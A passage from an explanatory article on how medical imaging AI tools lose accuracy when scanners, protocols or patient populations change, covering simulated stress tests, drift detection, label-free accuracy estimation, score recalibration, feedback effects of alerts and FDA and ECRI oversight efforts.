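Counterfactual images were clearly better for two of the five scanners. For the IDC machine, the best corruption came equally close, but only the counterfactual images correctly predicted that the classifiers would do better on real IDC images. For the Senograph 2000D, the simple corruptions predicted almost no drop, so the real drop must be close to their errors of 0.033 to 0.040. The counterfactual images had an error of 0.031, so they missed most of the drop too.

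A hospital choosing between models needs to know which will work best with its scanner, and the X-ray results are weaker evidence of this than the 0.93 suggests. The study pooled 18 classifiers, nine for each of two scanner changes, one of which lowered performance while the other raised it. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.49. A simulation that always distinguished the two changes but ranked the nine classifiers within each at random would score about 0.53. The test therefore predicted which scanner change would do harm, but there is little sign that it predicted which classifiers would lose the most performance. Agreement was higher (0.83) when the scanner and the patients' sex changed together, but random ranking within the groups would have given at most about 0.77.

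The method may be less widely useful than the study suggests, for two reasons. First, the generative model was trained on images from the target scanners, though not from the test patients, so it could not have simulated a scanner that was missing from its training data. The method still saves a hospital the work of confirming diagnoses, since it needs only images and the name of the scanner. Second, each scanner's patients may also have differed in ways other than age and diagnosis, which the researchers matched. If one scanner mostly served sicker people, the generative model could have learned to make patients look sicker, and the simulated drop would match the real one partly because of the patients' illness rather than the scanner.

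*MedQ-Deg* (2026) tests how well general-purpose AI models answer questions about degraded medical images, and it provides some evidence that simple simulated corruptions predict real failures. The models ranked similarly on artificially degraded images and on 2,000 images with real faults. This helps with choosing a model, but a model can keep its rank while losing far more accuracy than the simulation suggested. Real faults such as blur are also easier to simulate than the effects of switching to another manufacturer's scanner.

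In *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared models' errors on simulated and real CT scans when the patient population changed. They trained models to estimate body fat and muscle from CT scans, deliberately choosing training patients whose body size was a misleading clue. They then tested the models on real patients for whom the clue no longer worked, and on artificial scans with the same mix of sex, age, height and weight as those patients.

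| Average error, in percentage points | Body fat | Muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients like those in training | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Real patients from the new group | 3.66 | 5.54 |
| Estimate for the new group from reweighting the old one | 1.31 | 1.65 |

Reweighting missed the problem almost entirely. The artificial scans revealed it, with errors above 3 points for both models. But these errors closely matched the real ones only after the researchers discarded artificial patients whose body composition didn't fit the new group. A hospital could do that only if it already knew how body size and fat were related in its patients, and that relationship was what had changed. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had built the flaw into the models.

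### False alarms and false comfort

A simulation can make a sound tool fail. If an editing program moves the edge of a lung but the researchers keep the old outline as the right answer, they will mark a correct new outline as wrong. Generated images may also contain faint artefacts that no scanner produces, and a network may react to them. Killeen and colleagues checked for this by passing real scans through their image generator without editing them. The models' errors hardly changed, so the generator itself wasn't causing the failures.

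Simulating settings that no hospital uses can also cause false alarms. The F1 scores of 0.03 and 0.02 in the MS test come from combining the shortest echo time with the shortest inversion time. Posselt and colleagues found each extreme in the literature or in real scans, but they warn that typical protocols don't necessarily combine them. A developer might therefore reject a network for failing on scans that no hospital makes.

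False reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm, because the tool is then used on patients. Sometimes the simulated change is too weak, as with the Senograph 2000D, or an edit removes the clue it was supposed to leave in the image. If the program deletes the chest tube along with the pneumothorax, a classifier that relies on the tube will correctly report a healthy lung and pass the test.

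Most often, though, nobody simulates the change that causes the failure. The kidney model described earlier failed because new images arrived as PNG files instead of JPEGs. Its developers could have simulated many ultrasound machines without finding the fault, but converting a few files would have revealed it in minutes. A stress test covers only the changes its designers think of, so a model that passes one still needs a silent trial.

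### Designing a useful test

Suppose the team with the invented Alzheimer's tool wants to know whether it will work at a hospital with many different FLAIR protocols. The team can first read the settings stored with the past year's scans and list the combinations that staff used. Testing those combinations makes the team less likely to report failures that occur only under impossible protocols, or to miss real failures because the tested range is too narrow. The team should also trace how a scan gets from the machine to the tool, and include changes of file format, compression and missing inputs. If time is short, the team should spend more of it on MRI than on CT, since *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* found larger performance losses for MRI.

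Next, the team has to vary settings together, because testing them one at a time can miss larger losses. According to the fitted surface, SegResNet's score falls from 0.45 to 0.24 if only the echo time drops to 84 milliseconds, and to 0.30 if only the inversion time drops to 2,200 milliseconds. If both change, the score falls to 0.02, which is lower than the 0.09 predicted by adding the two losses.

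Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since two settings with seven values each need 49 tests, but five would need 16,807. A quadratic surface for five settings has only 21 coefficients, and a standard design can estimate them from 43 combinations: 32 corners, two points along each setting's axis and the centre. The team would replace any corner that no hospital uses with the nearest realistic combination. It should also check the surface at a few extra points, because a smooth curve wouldn't fit a sudden failure between two tested settings.

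The simulation needs two controls. One is to run it with the settings unchanged, which should leave the tool's results the same. The other is to test a model with a known flaw, as Killeen and colleagues did, to check that the simulation can expose a bad model. Best of all, the team could scan a few volunteers or consenting patients under two of the protocols and compare the real change in the tool's scores with the simulated change. Ten people would be too few to measure accuracy but enough to notice, for example, that every score had risen by 0.15.

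Before running the simulation, the team should write down what counts as a pass. The criteria should use the threshold that doctors will use, because the AUROC can stay the same while false positives rise, as on the invented hospital's scanner. For example, the team might allow sensitivity and specificity to each fall by at most 0.05 under any protocol in regular use, and at most 5% of patients to get a different result. The team can count these patients because the same patients appear in every version. If earlier comparisons show that the simulation tends to understate real drops by 0.03, the team should lower the limit for simulated drops from 0.05 to 0.02.

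The rule should also specify what to do after a failure, which need not mean abandoning the tool. At an inversion time of 2,800 milliseconds, nnU-Net's fitted score stays within 0.05 of its original value if the echo time is at least about 124 milliseconds. If real scans confirmed that limit, a hospital could set the software to refuse scans with shorter echo times, or ask its radiologists to stay above the limit for patients whose scans the tool will analyze.

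## Whether falling accuracy can be detected without confirmed diagnoses

A tool that passes every test before it goes live can still lose accuracy later. An update to a scanner's software can reduce accuracy overnight, but the diagnoses that would reveal the drop arrive slowly or not at all. In breast screening, no biopsy result exists when the tool reads the mammogram, and a missed cancer may not be found for two years. Many patients whom a tool clears never have a test that could show it was wrong.

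Until diagnoses are confirmed, a hospital has only the images and the tool's scores. It can use them to detect that the inputs have changed, to estimate the tool's current accuracy, or to correct the scores. Detecting a change doesn't require diagnoses, but estimating accuracy requires an assumption about how images relate to disease, and correcting the scores safely requires knowing why they changed.

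### Detecting a change in the images

A two-sample test checks whether two groups of images could plausibly have come from the same source. Suppose a hospital takes 500 images from the period when it validated the tool and 500 from last month. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a program calculates how similar the features of each pair of images are. A common measure of the difference between the groups is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

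MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.22. To see whether chance could explain this, the program shuffles all 1,000 images into two random groups of 500 and repeats the calculation, usually several hundred times. If 9 of 999 shuffles give 0.22 or more, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.01. A hospital that tests every week and raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 can expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

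*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The X-rays ran from 2016 to 2020 and included the first wave of COVID-19. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed.

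The stable AUROC shows that the usual measure of performance can stay almost the same when the patients change greatly. It doesn't show that the model coped well with COVID-19, because the disease was not one of the 14 findings. An average can also hide a loss on a single finding, and scores for individual findings did change more than the average in response to simulated changes.

The tests needed many images to detect subtler changes. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined test detected a change in the sex ratio once the researchers had replaced 40% of the newer images with images of men. With 500 in each group, it never detected the change. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000, and one that takes 20 a day would need more than six months.

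Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. Replacing 5% of the images with those of people aged 18 to 35 was enough to set off the alarm, but for people over 65 it took 30%. The groups' original sizes explain part of this difference. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled their share, while replacing 30% raised the share of older people only from 62% to about 73%.

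Even a hospital that regularly confirms some diagnoses can benefit from monitoring the tool's input data. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a fixed monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women. If the tool is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, the hospital will measure an error rate of 6.5%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.5%, but the hospital will still measure 6.5% until someone notices the change and adjusts the sample.

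### Why an alarm may be harmless

A network calculates its output from its internal features, and some changes in those features cancel out. Suppose the output depends only on 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are features. If a new scanner adds 1 to h₁ and subtracts 2 from h₂ in every image, the features clearly change but every prediction stays the same.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built changes of this kind into two chest X-ray networks. No prediction changed in any of the six cases, but a test on the features raised an alarm in all of them, while a test on the outputs raised none. The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

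Neither alarm rate measures how much harm the alterations did, so the team also checked which signals predicted it. The average shift in predicted probability best predicted rises in the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average rise. But for losses of AUROC, the same signal did 63% worse than guessing the average, and a feature-based signal did best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of loss matters to it before choosing what to monitor.

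These rankings of signals are tentative because the alterations were artificial and both networks had AUROCs below the team's minimum of 0.75. The result about harmless alarms is firmer because it also appeared in two other networks that met the quality standard set for them.

Some drift alarms coincide with real drops in performance. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a drift test detected a sudden switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machines, and the model's AUROC also fell.

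Another approach is to train a second model to predict how wrong the first one is on each case, and raise an alarm only if the predicted errors increase. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels (2024)* found that the second model need not be very accurate. Its predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but with suitable cut-offs it still caught 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false positives. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on chest X-rays, where the second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation and was of little use. They consider this a weak test of the method.

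### Estimating accuracy from the tool's confidence

If a tool's probabilities are well calibrated, a hospital can estimate the tool's accuracy by adding them up. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so the estimate is too high unless someone corrects the probabilities first. MOVAL, a free tool that Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, does this in three steps.

**Confidence.** For each patient, the network produces a raw score z for every possible diagnosis. The usual formula turns these into probabilities:

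pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

The network's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any answer. If the raw scores are 2 for disease and 0 for no disease, the probability of disease is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88.

To calibrate confidence separately for each class, the program needs patients with known diagnoses from the original hospital. Suppose the network gave every patient it labelled as diseased a confidence of 0.88, but only 73% of them had the disease. The program divides their raw scores by a number called the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches that percentage. A temperature of 2 works here because it lowers the confidence from e² / (e² + 1), which is 0.88, to e¹ / (e¹ + 1), which is 0.73. Patients labelled as healthy get a separate temperature. Older methods use one temperature for everyone, which can match the overall accuracy but leave the network too confident about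 common diagnoses and not confident enough about rare ones.

The program applies the same temperatures to new patients without knowing their diagnoses. Suppose the tool flags 200 of 1,000 new patients, whose calibrated probability of disease averages 0.73, and clears the other 800, whose probability of being healthy averages 0.95. The expected counts are 146 true positives, 54 false positives, 760 true negatives and 40 missed cases. These give an estimated accuracy of 0.91, a sensitivity of 0.78 and a PPV of 0.73.

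MOVAL can also use other measures of confidence, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the diagnoses, and other ways of calibrating them. One method sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of validation patients above it equals the share the network classified correctly, then counts how many new patients are above it. The full version averages three such methods. It needs only about 60 labelled examples per class for classification, or six labelled scans for outlining structures in three dimensions.

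### How well the estimates matched

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks in 6,572 settings. They report that it cut the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation (outlining structures in an image). The table gives average errors in percentage points, and the segmentation figures are for the F1 score.

| Task | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
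| Accuracy, skin lesions | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| F1, heart MRI | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| F1, prostate and brain MRI | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The 43% matches the skin lesion task, in which the team trained a network on one collection of photographs and tested it on seven from other institutions. Seven collections are few to base a percentage on. The comparison also favors MOVAL, because an older calibration method paired with a less common measure of confidence had an error of 4.9 points, and MOVAL's improvement over that is about 20%. The gain over using no calibration is much larger, since the raw probabilities were off by 20.8 points.

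The other two classification tasks used everyday photographs with artificial faults. Averaged over all three tasks, MOVAL's estimates were off by 3 points for accuracy, 16 for sensitivity and 24 for PPV. A PPV estimate that could easily be off by 24 points does not justify keeping a tool in use. Li and colleagues advise treating such estimates as rough indications when the disease is very rare or its prevalence has changed, and confirming them on a modest number of diagnosed patients.

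*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods on chest X-rays from three large public datasets. The estimates of accuracy were off by 0.007 on average for new patients from the same dataset and by 0.05 for patients from another. The larger error is as big as many of the drops in accuracy a hospital would want to detect.

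Ranking models may be easier than estimating how good each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift (2026)* ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital without using any of that hospital's diagnoses. In the best case, the rank correlation with their true performance was 0.943, meaning only two adjacent models were in the wrong order.

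### When the estimates fail

Suppose the 1,000 patients in the example come in after a medical society has adopted a stricter definition of the disease. Their scans and scores would be the same as before, but only 100 of the 200 flagged patients would meet the new definition, along with 20 of the other 800.

| | Estimate without diagnoses | Truth, old definition | Truth, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
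| True positives | 146 | 146 | 100 |
| False positives | 54 | 54 | 100 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| PPV | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

No program could detect this loss from the images and scores, because they are identical whether or not accuracy has fallen. Confirming the diagnosis in 100 flagged patients would reveal it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate made without diagnoses can come with a general guarantee.

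A network can also give a high probability to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the classifier described earlier, which detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, gives everyone with a tube a 0.95 probability of having a collapsed lung. At the original hospital, 95 of every 100 patients with a tube did have one. Another hospital takes most of its X-rays after the lung has re-expanded, so only 30 of every 100 patients with a tube still have a collapsed lung, but the classifier still gives all of them a probability of 0.95.

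Flühmann and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. They added white bars to chest X-rays so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images, then reduced the match in the test images. The estimates fell as the model got worse, but not far enough, so they were too optimistic when the model was making the most errors. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) gives a general reason. A network's probabilities reflect how much the diagnoses overlap among familiar images, but are a poor guide to errors on images unlike any in its training data.

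Changes in prevalence also make these methods less reliable. All the estimators in the chest X-ray study performed poorly when the researchers changed the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from its original 38%. In the invented Alzheimer's example, a score of 0.90 corresponded to a risk of only 0.16 after the tool was moved to the hospital, so an accuracy estimate that used 0.90 as the risk would be far too high.

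Other methods adjust for a change in the mix of patients. They train a classifier to tell old patients from new ones and give more weight to the old patients who most resemble the new. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) uses such weights to recalibrate a model. In more than 900 combinations of models and US census data, this gave better estimates than any other method tested. But weighting can't help if the relation between the disease and the inputs has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume this relation is unchanged. It also notes that researchers have mostly studied population changes and data faults separately, although hospitals can have both at once.

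### Correcting the scores after a scanner change

If a new scanner changes a tool's scores but not their order, a hospital can convert them back to the old scale. Roschewitz and colleagues did this for mammograms in 2023 by replacing each score from the new scanner with the score of the same rank in a reference set from the old one, using linear interpolation between known points.

With the invented Alzheimer's tool, the eleventh-lowest score among the twenty patients was 0.55 on the clinic's scanner. The hospital's scanner raised every score by 0.15, so the eleventh-lowest score there is 0.70, and the program changes it back to 0.55. After it has done this for every score, specificity returns from 0.60 to 0.90 and sensitivity from 1.00 to 0.90, without changing the threshold or using any diagnoses.

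Mammograms from about 250 women on the new scanner were enough for the correction to work well. It cut the calibration error on a new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original machine. Each scanner gets its own correction, so an update to one machine doesn't affect the others. In a simulated software update that made the images sharper, the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted at once, and a correction based on the previous two weeks of scores soon restored it. Like other kinds of recalibration, the correction can't reverse a fall in AUROC.

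The largest benefit came on a scanner whose images were all from Hungary, while the reference images were British. The two groups of women may also have differed, so the study doesn't show that the scanner alone changed the scores.

The method assumes that the disease is about as common as before. Suppose the Alzheimer's tool moves to the hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, but this time the scanner is identical. Half the scores in the reference set were above the threshold, so the correction pushes half of the hospital's scores above it too. The tool then flags 5,000 of every 10,000 patients, and at most 200 of those flagged have the disease. PPV is 4% or less, compared with 16% without the correction.

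An increase in disease is more dangerous. A pneumonia tool might normally flag 10% of patients. If 30% had pneumonia during an epidemic, the correction would still hold the flagged share at 10%, so the tool would miss at least two-thirds of the pneumonia cases.

A hospital that knows its new prevalence can avoid this by choosing a reference set with the same prevalence. If it doesn't, it has to work out why the scores moved. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a procedure for this:

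1. Test the image features and the tool's scores separately for a change.
2. If either has changed, estimate the new prevalence from the scores.
3. Resample the old images so that they have the estimated prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the change to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a second comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed too.

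With 500 images, the procedure correctly identified a pure change of prevalence in 85% of trials on average, and a pure change of scanner or image source in 89%. When both changed at once, it was right in 77% of trials on chest X-rays and 79% on mammograms, even with about 1,000 images. A hospital that corrected its scores automatically would therefore sometimes make the wrong correction. The procedure also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, although the hospital can often tell from its own records. The 2023 mammography study suggests waiting a few days between detecting a change and correcting for it, so that someone can look for other causes.

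### When an alert changes the outcome

Confirmed diagnoses can mislead too once doctors start acting on a tool's alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The tool flags 100 patients, including 60 of those who would deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the 60 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
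| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The tool is as accurate as before and has spared 30 patients, but the records make it appear to be failing. Retraining it on these records would make it worse, because the new version would underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are.

Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests and treatment that define sepsis. In cancer screening, doctors mostly biopsy people whom the tool or a radiologist has flagged. If a tool flags 80 of 100 cancers and only 5 of the other 20 are diagnosed during the study, its sensitivity appears to be 80/85, or 94%, rather than 80%.

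The surest way to measure accuracy is to withhold the alerts for a random group of patients, but few doctors would accept that for a tool they believe saves lives. A hospital can more easily ask experts to review a random sample of unflagged scans, which would reveal some of the missed cancers. For sepsis, it can record when staff saw each alert and what they did next, so that analysts can separate patients who got early treatment from those who didn't. The two groups still wouldn't be fully comparable, since doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

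### Who does the watching

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use. The agency issued it on 30 September 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and took comments until 1 December. The agency noted that makers mostly evaluate their devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as hospitals change. It sought information on methods already in wide clinical use, including what triggers a closer investigation and how hospitals combine automated monitoring with expert review. The document states that it proposes no policy.

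A year later, the FDA gave ECRI, a nonprofit organisation that collects reports of problems with medical devices, a contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract at a conference on 18 November 2026 (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build the framework, but Schabacker named none and gave no timetable. ECRI has also opened its existing reporting network to problems with AI and has begun to receive reports.

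A shared framework would help most with the shortage of data at small hospitals. A hospital that needs six months to collect 4,000 X-rays can't detect a subtle change quickly, but twenty such hospitals with the same scanner and software could do so in under two weeks if they pooled their results. A reporting network is less suited to detecting subtle changes because it relies on staff noticing failures, and a slow rise in missed cases is hard to notice from any one ward.

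Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Someone has to be able to overrule it for one patient, suspend it for a whole unit and decide when it is safe to use again. Since many alarms are harmless, a hospital could check recent cases after an alarm and suspend the tool only if the check finds that accuracy has fallen. If the tool replaces one of two radiologists in breast screening, the hospital could bring back the second radiologist while it investigates.
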